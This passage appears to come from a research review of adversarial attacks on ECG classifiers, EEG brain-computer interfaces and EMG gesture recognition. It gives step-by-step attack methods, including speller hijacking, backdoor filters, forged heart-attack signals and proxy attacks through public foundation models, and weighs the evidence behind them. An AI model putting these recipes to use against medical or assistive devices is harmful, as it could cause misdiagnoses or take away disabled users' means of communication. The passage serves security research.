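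With the smoothness penalty, the attack succeeded every time for 11 of the 12 pairs. The exception was changing other rhythms to atrial fibrillation, where it succeeded in 99.72% of cases, or all but one in 360. Adding a small ℓ2 term raised the success rate to 100% for all 12 pairs. With only an ℓ2 penalty, the lowest success rate was 95%, for changing other rhythms to "normal".

These rates are not directly comparable with Han and colleagues' 74%, because this attack has no fixed limit on the perturbation and can use a larger one for a difficult recording. Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020) later ran the same attack on 120 ECGs and measured an average perturbation ℓ2 norm of 28.5 (*Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*). Their recordings had 9,000 samples and were normalised to a standard deviation of 1, so the typical change per sample was 28.5/√9,000,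 or 0.30 standard deviations. For an ECG with a standard deviation of 200 µV, that is 60 µV, at least six times the change that Han and colleagues allowed. The larger perturbations probably explain much of the difference in success rates.

Anyone who can edit the file could also replace it with another patient's ECG. Chen and colleagues point out that ECGs are often as individual as fingerprints, so a system could catch the swap by comparing the file with the patient's earlier recordings. An adversarial perturbation leaves those individual features almost intact.

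### What small reader studies can show

Chen and colleagues tested how visible the alterations were to two groups of people. One group was 57 people without medical training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw an original ECG with two altered versions, made with different penalties, and chose the version that looked closer to the original. Five people judged each set, giving 9,000 judgements in total. The majority chose the version made with the smoothness penalty over the one made with the ℓ2 penalty in 81% of sets. The result was closer, at 60% to 40%, between the smoothness penalty alone and the two penalties combined.

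This is good evidence that the smoothness penalty makes the perturbation less conspicuous. Every participant had to choose between two altered traces, however, so the result does not show that people fail to notice the perturbation.

Three cardiologists classified 48 shuffled ECGs: 12 originals and three altered versions of each. All three gave every altered ECG the same class as its original. The only disagreement with the dataset's labels came when one cardiologist classified an unaltered recording of atrial fibrillation as "other".

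A perfect score on only 12 altered ECGs for each version of the attack doesn't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If a cardiologist would change the diagnosis for 22% of such ECGs, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no change in 12. Using three cardiologists helps less than it seems, because they all read the same traces. Han and colleagues' 250 pairs give a much tighter estimate, but two clinicians are too few to show how much readers differ.

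The clinicians' tasks also differed between studies. Chen and colleagues asked cardiologists for a diagnosis. The cardiologists gave the right one, although they apparently saw the perturbation and attributed it to instrument noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that most of the changes fell in the valleys of the trace, whereas the cardiologists judged the rhythm from the intervals between peaks. Han and colleagues had clinicians compare two traces side by side, which makes a small difference easier to spot than in ordinary work but may also encourage the answer "same class". The closest test of whether an attack goes unnoticed would be to mix a few altered ECGs into a normal day's work and see whether clinicians reported a problem, but nobody did this.

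### Attacks that need only the final label

Lam and colleagues attacked the same 34-layer network without using its parameters or even its class probabilities. Their boundary attack submits an ECG, reads the predicted class and decides what to try next. It works backwards compared with PGD:

1. Start with a real ECG from the target class, such as a normal one, which the network already labels "normal".
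2. Add smoothed random noise that keeps the ECG at about the same distance from the recording under attack, for example one with atrial fibrillation.
3. Move a short way towards that recording.
4. Keep the result if the network still answers "normal", and otherwise discard it. Then repeat from step 2.

After many rounds, the ECG looks almost like the one with atrial fibrillation, but the network still labels it "normal". The noise has to be smoothed here too. Lam and colleagues first averaged it over 5 samples, but that left the trace jagged, so they settled on 41 samples, or about 137 milliseconds.

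The attack used an average of 31,564 queries per ECG. If a service accepted only live 30-second recordings, that many queries would take 11 days of continuous recording. An attacker who can upload files could send them much faster, but the service could easily notice so many nearly identical uploads.

The final perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 10.9, or 0.11 standard deviations per sample, which is 62% less than in the white-box attack by Chen and colleagues on the same pairs. The boundary attack uses all its queries to reduce the ℓ2 distance, whereas Chen and colleagues designed theirs mainly to produce a smooth perturbation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an attacker is better off without the model's parameters.

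Lam and colleagues report a success rate of 98.3%, which is the share of adversarial ECGs (118 of 120) that two physicians judged close enough to the originals for a human to read both the same way. The rate does not measure how easily the network is fooled, because the attack always stays within the target class and so every ECG it produces is misclassified. Both failures were attempts to get another rhythm labelled "too noisy".

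Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli, in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* (2022), measured how the number of queries affects the size of the change needed to fool a network. They used HopSkipJump, a boundary attack that needs fewer queries because it estimates the gradient from the network's outputs for a set of random changes. They attacked a copy of a well-known arrhythmia network, with an accuracy of about 91%. The median ℓ2 distance fell from 42.8 with 2,500 queries to 19.7 with 15,000, and the smallest distance in each batch fell from 6.4 to 1.7.

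Nemoto and colleagues, without input from clinicians, found the closest adversarial examples practically indistinguishable from the original ECGs, but the median examples made with 2,500 or 5,000 queries had noticeable perturbations. An attacker who needs any misclassified ECG can pick the best of a hundred, but should expect the median result when altering a particular patient's ECG.

A boundary attack stops just past one network's decision boundary, so a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify the perturbed ECG correctly. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) describes boundary attacks on five undefended networks, which produced 250 to 300 adversarial ECGs per network. Networks with various defences then classified these ECGs well, but the perturbations may simply have transferred poorly. The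 study did not attack the defended networks directly, because a boundary attack would again have succeeded by construction.

### Forged heart attacks in 12-lead ECGs

Jia and Liao argue in *SCAR* that microvolt-level attacks matter little in a clinic, because a cardiologist will recognise the perturbation as jitter, ignore it and overrule the network. They call this the "human firewall" and propose to get past it by visibly changing the ECG to resemble a disease.

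The reader studies partly support them. If clinicians still read an altered ECG correctly, the attack does harm only when nobody checks the network's output, or when the person checking trusts it over their own reading of the ECG. But such situations exist. Han and colleagues were concerned about consumer devices that record more ECGs than clinicians can read, and Chen and colleagues describe a cardiologist who alters ECGs to get false claims past an insurer's software.

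The description of small perturbations as high-frequency jitter is less convincing. It fits plain PGD, but Han and colleagues, whom Jia and Liao cite for the 10 µV limit, smoothed their perturbations to avoid such jitter. *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models* found that arrhythmia networks are highly sensitive at 0–5 Hz, which also counts against it. In *CPR*, another paper from the same month, Jia and Liao (2025) themselves single out smooth perturbations as a threat to 12-lead classifiers because they resemble real heart activity.

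*SCAR* computes one universal perturbation for all recordings. It allows changes of up to 100 µV in the limb leads and the chest lead V1, and up to 200 µV in the chest leads V2 to V6. The perturbation stays below 15 Hz, and the method smooths the gradient over 50 milliseconds at every step. Jia and Liao computed the perturbation using a convolutional network, and it changed that network's output for 82% of PTB-XL recordings.

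The same perturbation changed the output of a residual network for 58% of recordings, and of a network that combines convolutions with a transformer for 31%. For comparison, Jia and Liao ran a standard universal attack at the same amplitude and filtered its perturbation afterwards. This attack changed the output for 80% of recordings on the original network, 17% on the residual network and 35% on the combined one. Smoothing the perturbation while computing it therefore greatly improved transfer to the residual network, but almost all of the success on the original network came from the larger amplitude.

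Small perturbations also work on 12-lead ECGs if the attacker computes a new one for each recording. Jia and Liao report that PGD reduced the robustness of their standard models to 4.1%. The 10 µV perturbation was too small because the attacker had to use the same one for everyone.

The table converts the size of the changes to microvolts where possible, assuming an ECG with a standard deviation of 200 µV. The averages for Chen and colleagues and for Lam and colleagues are root-mean-square values, while the other figures in microvolts are upper limits.

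| Attack | Access to the network | Size of the change | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | parameters | at most 10 µV (probable unit) | 74% of correctly classified ECGs |
| Chen and colleagues | parameters | about 60 µV on average | nearly 100%, with a chosen target |
| Lam and colleagues | final label only | about 23 µV on average | 100% by construction |
| Nemoto and colleagues | final label only | median ℓ2 norm of 19.7 after 15,000 queries, no unit given | 100% by construction |
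| Jia and Liao, *SCAR* | parameters of one network | at most 100 or 200 µV, depending on the lead | 82% on that network, 31–58% on two others |

### Is a forged ECG an adversarial example?

In 90.2% of *SCAR*'s successful attacks, the network classified the ECG as showing a myocardial infarction (a heart attack), although the method does not target a particular class. Jia and Liao attribute this to the perturbation, which adds ST elevation to healthy ECGs. ST elevation is a raised stretch of the trace after the QRS complex, and is one of the main signs cardiologists use to recognise an infarction. The usual thresholds are 100 µV in most leads and 150–250 µV in V2 and V3, depending on the patient's age and sex. The changes that *SCAR* permits are therefore about as large as the ST elevation cardiologists look for.

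This creates a problem for the definition of an adversarial example, which requires the original class to remain correct for the altered recording. If the correct class is whatever the trace shows, a healthy ECG altered to have convincing ST elevation is now an ECG of a suspected infarction. The network classifies it correctly, so the attack is forgery rather than an adversarial example. If the correct class depends on the patient's actual condition, the network is wrong, but any cardiologist who saw only the trace would be wrong too.

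The first meaning is more useful for judging a network. A network that ignored the forged ST elevation might also miss a real infarction, so resistance to this attack is not always desirable. Protection against forgery has to come from other measures, such as checking that the file is unaltered, comparing it with earlier ECGs, or taking a second recording.

It is still uncertain whether *SCAR* produces convincing infarctions. A universal perturbation lines up differently with the heartbeats in each recording, so a bump that falls just after the QRS complex in one patient may fall on the P wave in another. Jia and Liao do not describe aligning the recordings by heartbeat, and they show the forged ST elevation in a single example. They write that cardiologists confirmed the changes as plausible, but they don't give the number of cardiologists or ECGs, or the results.

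A reader study in which cardiologists diagnosed the altered ECGs without seeing the originals could settle the matter. An altered ECG that they diagnosed as an infarction would be a forgery, while one they still read as healthy would be an adversarial example in the usual sense. If they asked for a new recording because of interference, the attack would have failed to go unnoticed.

The same question arises for other methods that aim for realistic ECGs. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), a study of children with congenital heart disease, perturbs a compressed description of the ECG instead of the individual samples, so that the result stays close to real recordings. It does this for borderline cases, those near the network's decision boundary, to create extra training data. But a realistic ECG can still belong to the other class, and in borderline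 cases even a small change could justify a different diagnosis.

### Foundation models

All the networks described so far were trained for particular diagnoses, but ECG research is now moving to foundation models. In *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence*, Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues (2026) expect such models to run on smartwatches and pass their findings to language models that advise on treatment. No published study appears to have tested whether adversarial perturbations make an ECG foundation model misclassify recordings.

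The existing robustness tests use noise, missing leads and unfamiliar patients. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *TolerantECG*, train a foundation model on ECGs with as few as one of the 12 leads and with recorded noise at up to ten times the signal's power. Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, compare foundation models on ten kinds of task from eight datasets, including ECGs recorded during exercise and patients from other countries, but none of these tasks involves an attacker.

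*TRACE* (2026) comes closer, because it adds perturbations of a stated size to the inputs of several networks, including ECGFounder, one of the leading foundation models. The perturbations are random noise with a standard deviation 0.2 times the signal's own, a slow drift, and the loss of some leads. ECGFounder outperformed all the other networks on CPSC2018 under every condition, but not on the other two datasets.

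Such results say little about attacks, because a model can do well in a noise test and still fail against PGD.

A Korea University project (2026) attacks four foundation models, including ECGFounder, to breach patients' privacy rather than to fool the models. It reconstructs patients' ECGs from embeddings, the lists of numbers the models produce to summarise each recording. The attacker needs only a limited set of queries and answers.

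Foundation models may also make it easier to cause misdiagnoses. Lunelli and colleagues could compare ECGFounder and two other models by outside groups because their parameters are public. If a hospital adapts one of these models to its own task, an attacker already has most of the network and could use that part to compute perturbations. *SW-ProxyCE* examines how such perturbations transfer to adapted EEG models, but nobody seems to have done the same for ECGs.

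## How easily are EEG decoders and brain-computer interfaces fooled?

An attacker who knows an EEG decoder and can edit the recording can reverse almost all of its decisions by changing each sample by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A perturbation prepared in advance can also make a speller type a letter the attacker chooses. These attacks work much better on some users than on others, and they are less reliable against a model the attacker has never seen. Dongrui Wu of Huazhong University of Science and Technology is an author of almost all the attack studies, so there is little independent confirmation.

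### Three networks and three tasks

Zhang and Wu attacked EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on three tasks. The networks had to detect P300s in recordings from eight people, tell four imagined movements apart in recordings from nine, and detect error-related negativity (ERN), a brain response to feedback that something has gone wrong, in recordings from sixteen.

FGSM needs the correct class of each trial, which a real attacker may not know. Zhang and Wu instead used the class the network predicts, so the perturbation pushes a trial away from that class, whether or not it is correct. They set the ℓ∞ bound ε on the normalised signals to 0.1 for P300 and ERN, and to 0.05 for imagined movements, where random noise affected the networks more.

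The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Chance is 50% for P300 and ERN and 25% for imagined movements. Each network was trained and tested on data from a single person. In the last two columns, the attacker has the training data but not the network, and computes the perturbation on a substitute network.

| Task | Network | Clean | White-box | Substitute with the same architecture | Substitutes with the other two architectures |
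|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 79 | 22 | 25 | 30, 65 |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 80 | 23 | 31 | 37, 67 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 77 | 24 | 33 | 62, 59 |
| ERN | EEGNet | 75 | 25 | 41 | 53, 67 |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 71 | 35 | 50 | 57, 65 |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 66 | 35 | 49 | 63, 61 |
| Imagined movement | EEGNet | 67 | 16 | 23 | 48, 36 |
| Imagined movement | DeepCNN | 53 | 26 | 38 | 51, 36 |
| Imagined movement | ShallowCNN | 75 | 17 | 23 | 62, 56 |

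The white-box results for P300 and ERN are close to the worst possible. With only two classes, pushing a trial away from a wrong answer makes the answer right, so an attack that reversed every decision would reduce balanced accuracy to 100% minus the clean accuracy. For EEGNet on P300, that is 21%, and Zhang and Wu measured 22%. When they tested EEGNet on people outside its training data, its accuracy on P300 fell from 63% to 38%, a smaller drop but still close to the minimum of 37%.

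An attacker without access to the network depends on guessing its architecture. P300 perturbations transferred well between EEGNet and DeepCNN, but much less well to or from ShallowCNN. This may be because the perturbations for EEGNet and DeepCNN were similar. EEGNet's had most of their energy at 3–5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds, and DeepCNN's were only a little more scattered. ShallowCNN's spread almost evenly over all times and frequencies.

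Two common processing steps, averaging responses and converting EEG to spectrograms, did not stop the white-box attack. P300 systems often average several responses to the same image to cancel noise. Averaging ten responses raised EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 72% to 97%, but it fell to 30% when Zhang and Wu perturbed each response before averaging, and to 3% when they perturbed the average itself. They also attacked a network that classifies imagined movements from spectrograms instead of raw EEG. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, because an attacker can compute gradients through the conversion to a spectrogram.

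### Learning about a decoder by querying it

For the black-box attack, Zhang and Wu trained the target networks on recordings from most of the people in each dataset and gave the attacker recordings from the remaining one or two. The attacker submits these recordings to the BCI and trains a substitute model to reproduce its outputs. The attacker then shifts each recording in the direction that raises the substitute's loss, submits the shifted recordings to the BCI, and retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. Zhang and Wu allowed two rounds of shifting and retraining.

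When EEGNet was both the target and the attacker's substitute model, balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 42% on P300, from 76% to 33% on ERN, and from 56% to 23% on imagined movements. Attacks using other combinations were much weaker. A ShallowCNN substitute lowered EEGNet's accuracy on ERN only from 76% to 70%, and no substitute lowered DeepCNN's accuracy on imagined movements from 52% to below 44%. An attacker who buys a commercial BCI and knows nothing about its network might have to try several substitutes.

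Training a good substitute model takes many queries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review, describes how Jiang and colleagues reduced the number by synthesising EEG trials near the target's decision boundary, where each answer gives the most information about the boundary's position. For the same number of queries, their attack succeeded more often than Zhang and Wu's original version.

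An attacker can learn from each score a system returns. The review describes an attack by Maiorana and colleagues on a system that identifies people by their EEG and returns a score for how well a recording matches the stored template. The attacker alters a synthetic EEG, keeps the changes that raise the score, and repeats this until the system accepts the EEG as the victim's.

### Making a speller type another letter

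Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, attacked P300 and SSVEP spellers with the aim of replacing whatever the user wants to type with a letter of the attacker's choice. Their P300 speller flashes a whole row or column of the grid at a time. A classifier looks for a P300 in the 600 milliseconds of EEG after each flash, and the speller types the letter where the winning row and column cross. The attack works as follows:

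1. For every training response without a P300, compute the gradient direction that makes the classifier more likely to find one.
2. Scale these directions to the same length, add them up, filter the sum to 0.1–15 Hz and keep the first 350 milliseconds. This gives one fixed template.
3. To type Z, add the template to the EEG each time the row or column containing Z flashes.

The attacker prepares the template beforehand, whereas a live attack must wait for the user's EEG to compute one. The attacker still needs to know when each flash occurs.

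Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two users. With 15 flashes per row and column, the speller typed the intended letter 91% of the time for one and 93% for the other. Under attack, those rates fell to 4% and 5%, and the speller typed the attacker's letter 95% and 91% of the time. The perturbation had less than a hundredth of the signal's power while it was present. With five flashes, the attacker's success rate fell to 83% and 71%. Extra flashes make a P300 speller more reliable for its user but also give the attacker more opportunities to insert the template.

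A second test used recordings from eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis and can leave a speller as a person's only way to communicate. The attacker's success rate ranged from 3% to 100% across patients and averaged 55%. Four patients could type almost none of the letters they intended, while one still got 98% of them. A template computed for one patient almost never worked on another.

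SSVEP spellers were more uniformly vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues attacked one with 40 characters, each flickering at its own frequency between 8 and 15.8 Hz. Its classifier uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA). For each frequency, CCA finds the weighted mix of electrode signals that best matches sine waves at that frequency and its harmonics, and the speller types the character with the strongest match. The attacker uses 40 recordings from the user to compute a template that strengthens the match for the attacker's chosen character.

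The test covered the eight users, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. With perturbations at about a three-hundredth of the signal's power, the speller typed the attacker's character 91–100% of the time for five users, and 75%, 58% and 17% of the time for the other three. Zhang and colleagues attributed the resistance of the last two to individual differences. They also tried the same templates on a second classifier, filter-bank CCA, which applies CCA to several frequency bands and combines the results. The attack then succeeded 90–100% of the time for all eight users, and its success rate for the most resistant user rose from 17% to 90%, so resistance depended on the classifier as well as the person.

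### Square waves

The SSVEP templates look periodic and contain a component at the frequency of the attacker's target character. When Zhang and colleagues instead added a plain sine wave at a randomly chosen character frequency, with about the same power as the templates, the speller's accuracy still fell from 80–90% to 48–84%, depending on the user.

Bian and colleagues replaced the computed template with a square wave at the frequency of the desired character. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, this changes the output to that character almost 100% of the time, on both CCA and filter-bank CCA. The attack works at any starting phase, for different trial lengths and after the usual preprocessing. The attacker needs to know only the frequency, and doesn't need gradients, recordings of the user or the classifier's parameters. A square wave suits the attack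 because it contains odd harmonics of its frequency, and the classifier uses harmonics to identify the character.

The square wave, like the forged heart attacks of *SCAR*, raises the question of whether the classifier has misread the signal. An SSVEP classifier is supposed to find the dominant flicker frequency in the EEG, and the attacker has added a real oscillation at another frequency. The output is wrong because the user was looking at something else, but the altered signal does contain evidence for the attacker's character. The brain's response to a flicker is only a small part of the EEG, so an added wave can match it while remaining small compared with the whole signal. If that is why the attack works, the main weakness is the faintness of the response, and measuring frequencies more accurately would do little to fix it.

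### One perturbation for every trial

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, computed universal perturbations for the same three networks and tasks as Zhang and Wu. Their method, total loss minimisation, treats the perturbation v as the only variable and uses gradient descent to minimise

the average of log p_y(x + v) over the training trials, with |v(c,t)| ≤ ε.

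Here p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class, or to its predicted class if the attacker does not know the correct one. For a targeted attack, the method instead maximises the average log probability of the chosen class. It adjusts v on batches of trials, whereas the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues corrects v for one input at a time.

For networks trained and tested on the same person, the perturbations with ε = 0.2 (ℓ∞, on the normalised signals) lowered balanced accuracy to 50–53% on P300 and ERN and to 25–26% on imagined movements. These values are close to chance because the perturbation pushes nearly every trial into the same class, whatever the user does. On the P300 data, the decoder labelled almost every trial as a P300, although most contained none, so its ordinary accuracy was 17–20%. The older algorithm did nearly as well against EEGNet and DeepCNN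 but left ShallowCNN with a balanced accuracy of 62% on P300.

In the targeted version of the attack, the networks assigned 83–100% of trials to the class the attacker chose, even for people who were not in the training data. EEGNet, for example, classified 15% of trials as imagined foot movements normally and 99.9% under attack. Liu and colleagues warn that such a perturbation could turn every wheelchair command into "go forward".

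Universal perturbations appear to work better on these EEG tasks than on ECGs, where Jia and Liao found a limit of 10 µV too tight. A likely reason is that a BCI trial, unlike an ECG, starts at a known moment, such as the flash of an image, so a fixed perturbation always lines up with the same point in the brain's response.

The larger budget accounts for some of the damage, since random noise of the same maximum amplitude lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy on imagined movements from 61% to 48%. Liu and colleagues also added an identical waveform to all electrodes, which would be easier for an attacker to arrange. This left EEGNet at 66% on P300 and had no effect on ShallowCNN's 74% accuracy on imagined movements. A network has to compare electrodes over different parts of the head to recognise an imagined movement, and the comparison cancels any signal they share.

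### Drowsiness and seizures

Some EEG models output a number instead of a class, for example an estimate of how drowsy a driver is. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to shift this number by a chosen amount, which could make a drowsy driver appear alert. The review describes two methods by Meng and colleagues from 2019, one based on optimisation and one on gradients, for attacking estimates of driver fatigue and reaction time. Both produced EEG trials that looked like the originals but changed the estimates significantly, and the perturbations also worked on models other than the one used to compute them.

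The review reports a universal perturbation by Aminifar that made a seizure detector classify most seizure recordings as seizure-free, at an amplitude too small to notice. The detector was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. *RobustSeiz* showed that a single FGSM step can cause the same error in deep networks.

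In implants that stimulate the brain when they detect a seizure, false alarms could quickly drain the battery, while missed seizures would make the implant useless. The review describes both as possible consequences, not as the results of actual attacks on implants.

### Changing the filter instead of adding a signal

An attacker may not need to add anything to the EEG. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tamper with the signal processing that comes before the decoder. Their filter is a matrix W with one row and one column per electrode. It replaces the recording x with Wx, so each output channel becomes a weighted sum of all electrodes at the same moment. The identity matrix I would leave the signal unchanged. The attacker starts close to it and adjusts W to minimise

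−L(Wx, y) + α · MSE(Wx, x),

averaged over the training trials. The first term raises the decoder's loss, and the second, the mean squared difference between the filtered and original signals, keeps the change small. For 22 electrodes, W has only 484 entries. The same filter works on all trials, but the perturbation it causes, (W − I)x, varies with the user's own EEG.

A binary search then finds the largest α for which the filter still reduces the decoder's accuracy to chance on a set of validation trials. On new trials, the balanced accuracy of all three networks was also close to chance. Because the method is designed to stop at chance, the amount the filter has to change the signal is more informative than the accuracy. Meng and colleagues found that the change was barely visible in the traces, spectrograms and scalp maps.

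They also used a filter as the trigger for a backdoor. The attacker chooses a random filter close to the identity, applies it to 5% of the training trials and labels all of these with the desired class. After training, applying the filter made the decoder assign this class to more than 90% of trials from other classes in most combinations of decoder and dataset. *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier backdoor triggered by a narrow pulse in the EEG.

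The strength of the backdoor filter is uncertain. Meng and colleagues add random numbers with a variance of 0.05 to the matrix entries for half the channels. With 22 standardised channels, each affected channel would receive unwanted signal with 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 times its own power, which would be easy to notice. If 0.05 is instead the standard deviation, the added power is only about 5.5% of the channel's own.

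### Decoders that are not deep networks

Several of these attacks succeeded against decoders that contain no deep network. The P300 speller applied logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the covariances between electrodes, a combination that won a BCI competition in 2015. The SSVEP spellers used CCA, and Aminifar attacked a support vector machine. Meng and colleagues' adversarial filters reduced two older pipelines that combine electrodes with fixed weights and then apply logistic regression to chance performance.

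Replacing a network with an older decoder is therefore not a defence in itself. The result fits the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which requires only many input samples and a decision rule that the attacker can predict. The findings are also more relevant to existing devices because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, such pipelines dominate practical spellers. The basic version of CCA also has no training stage, so defenders cannot make it more robust by training it on perturbed examples.

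Older decoders gain some protection when the attacker aims at a neural network instead. Liu and colleagues tested universal perturbations computed on the three networks against decoders based on logistic regression. With ε = 0.2, balanced accuracy fell from 73% to between 56% and 68% on P300, depending on the network, but only from 65% to 64% on ERN. On imagined movements, it fell from 58% to between 26% and 30%, but random noise alone lowered it to 27%. At half the amplitude, the perturbations lowered accuracy more than noise did, to 28–32% compared with 42%.

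Zhang and Wu found a similar pattern with the competition-winning pipeline on averaged P300 responses. Its balanced accuracy was 89% on clean signals, 78% with random noise, and 55–70% with perturbations computed on neural networks. Direct attacks on the networks reduced their accuracy much further.

### Attacks through a public foundation model

*SW-ProxyCE* uses a public EEG encoder to attack a private model that someone else has adapted from it, without sending that model a single query. The attacker also needs a small set of labelled recordings for the same task, 20 per class in the main experiments. The attack has five steps:

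1. Pass the labelled recordings through the encoder, which turns each into an embedding.
2. Whiten the embeddings. Recordings of the same class vary a lot in some directions of the embedding space and little in others. Dividing by the standard deviation in each direction stops the most variable ones from dominating. So few recordings give poor estimates of the variances λⱼ, so the method first pulls each towards the average λ̄, using 0.6λⱼ + 0.4λ̄.
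3. Average the whitened embeddings of each class to get its prototype.
4. Whiten the embedding of the trial under attack, compute its cosine similarity to each prototype, and convert the similarities into a classification loss. The prototypes stand in for the private model's unknown last layer.
5. Take one FGSM step through the encoder with ε = 0.1 (ℓ∞, on z-scored signals) to raise this loss, and give the result to the private model.

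The experiments used three datasets, BNCI2014001 (imagined movements), CHB-MIT (seizures) and SEED (positive, neutral or negative emotions evoked by films). For each, the researchers adapted three encoders, LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod, both by training only a linear classifier on the encoder's output (a linear probe) and by adjusting all the parameters (full fine-tuning). They tested each model on people in the training data and on a new person, which makes 36 configurations.

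*SW-ProxyCE* lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 22.9 points, from 60.4% to 37.5%. A task-agnostic attack, which changes the embedding without regard to the classes, lowered it by only 5.9 points. The average fall under *SW-ProxyCE* was 31.8 points for linear probes and 14.0 for fully fine-tuned models. This difference makes sense because a linear probe still contains the exact encoder that the attacker used. The attack success rate, the share of correct decisions overturned, was 60% for linear probes and 28% for fine-tuned models.

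These averages conceal a wide range. The table shows eight of the 36 configurations, with balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Private model | Tested on | Chance | Clean | Random noise | Task-agnostic attack | SW-ProxyCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM, movements, linear probe | same person | 25 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 46.0 | 2.2 |
| Neuro-GPT, seizures, linear probe | new person | 50 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 7.2 |
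| CBraMod, seizures, linear probe | new person | 50 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 51.8 | 33.8 |
| LaBraM, emotions, fine-tuned | same person | 33 | 86.0 | 71.2 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| Neuro-GPT, seizures, fine-tuned | same person | 50 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 63.4 |
| CBraMod, emotions, fine-tuned | same person | 33 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 72.5 |
| CBraMod, seizures, fine-tuned | same person | 50 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 77.4 |
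| LaBraM, seizures, fine-tuned | same person | 50 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 60.6 |

Several private models performed poorly even before the attack. One seizure detector had a balanced accuracy of 54%, which is close to chance. But weak models do not explain the overall result, because *SW-ProxyCE* also lowered accuracy by 4 to 41 points, or 21 on average, in the four configurations with a clean accuracy above 80%, all of them fine-tuned. The new method contributed little to the largest of these drops, since the task-agnostic attack did almost as much damage and random noise alone lowered accuracy by 15 points.

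The choice of encoder made a big difference. Private versions of MIRepNet, a fourth encoder trained specifically for imagined movements and not included in the 36 configurations, lost 44 to 60 points. Fine-tuning gave no protection, and one fine-tuned version fell from 70% to 11%. An encoder that already separates the classes well gives the attacker better prototypes, and adapting it to the task may change it less.

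The experiments favour the attacker in two ways. First, the FGSM step uses the trial's correct class, whereas Zhang and Wu's version needs only a predicted one. An attacker targeting live commands would have to guess the class, and with models this inaccurate the guess would often be wrong. Second, the labelled examples come from the same dataset as the private model's training data, and in the tests on a familiar person they come from that person.

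*SW-ProxyCE* examines the second advantage by taking the examples from one person in a different imagined-movement dataset, recorded with other equipment. With 74 of these examples per class, accuracy on BNCI2014001 for people outside the training data fell by an average of 16.7 points. With examples from BNCI2014001 itself, it fell by 20.1 points at 20 per class and 30.3 points at 100. Examples from another dataset therefore still work, but are less useful. With one example per class, accuracy fell by 2 to 19 points, depending on the model.

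Whitening helps only if the method also corrects the poorly estimated variances. On the same dataset, the average fall with ordinary whitening was 13.6 points, about the same as with no whitening. Repeated gradient steps (PGD) made the attack slightly stronger, lowering average balanced accuracy across the 36 configurations to 34.4%, compared with 37.5% for the single step. With the budget halved to ε = 0.05, average balanced accuracy still fell to 44.8%.

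The modest clean accuracy of these models is typical of the field. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six EEG foundation models for ten tasks. The best averaged 70.7% balanced accuracy, while EEGNet, with about 3,400 parameters, reached 64.7%. When they added white noise with about three times the signal's power, BrainOmni lost 6.3 points and the others lost 12 to 20, averaged over eight of the tasks. In *SW-ProxyCE*, a perturbation with about a hundredth of the signal's power lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by 14 points. It did damage comparable to the white noise with roughly 300 times less power, although the tasks and models were not all the same.

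The noise test would also be a poor way to choose a secure model. BrainOmni resisted noise best, but it lost more accuracy than any other model when Širca and colleagues set about half the EEG channels to zero. Its resistance to noise did not extend even to missing channels, so the noise test gives little reason to expect resistance to perturbations computed by an attacker.

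## What is known about EMG, pulse and other body signals?

Researchers have barely tested EMG models against attackers. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* counts 44,900 publications with EMG in the title up to December 2021, but none of the 16 attack studies it lists focuses on EMG. Since then, one paper has reported a radio attack on a gesture armband, but some of its figures contradict each other. Published numbers are also scarce for pulse and eye-movement signals. The clearest results come from attacks that forge a person's identity, which differs from causing a wrong diagnosis or command.

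### A radio attack on a gesture armband

In *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks*, Hongyi Xie of ShanghaiTech University attacks EMGNet, a small convolutional network, through the Myo armband, which has eight dry electrodes and takes 200 samples per second. EMGNet converts each channel of a 52-sample window into a map of frequency content over time, then classifies the window as one of seven gestures, including rest. Its accuracy without an attack is 97.8%.

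The attack is white-box. Xie first runs 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255 (ℓ∞), measured on the network's input, with no value given in microvolts. A distant attacker can't time an ordinary PGD perturbation to start with the window, so the method averages the gradient over time, which leaves a steady mixture of tones. It also averages over the channels, because the same radio wave reaches every electrode. A transmitter then sends the tones continuously on a 433 MHz carrier.

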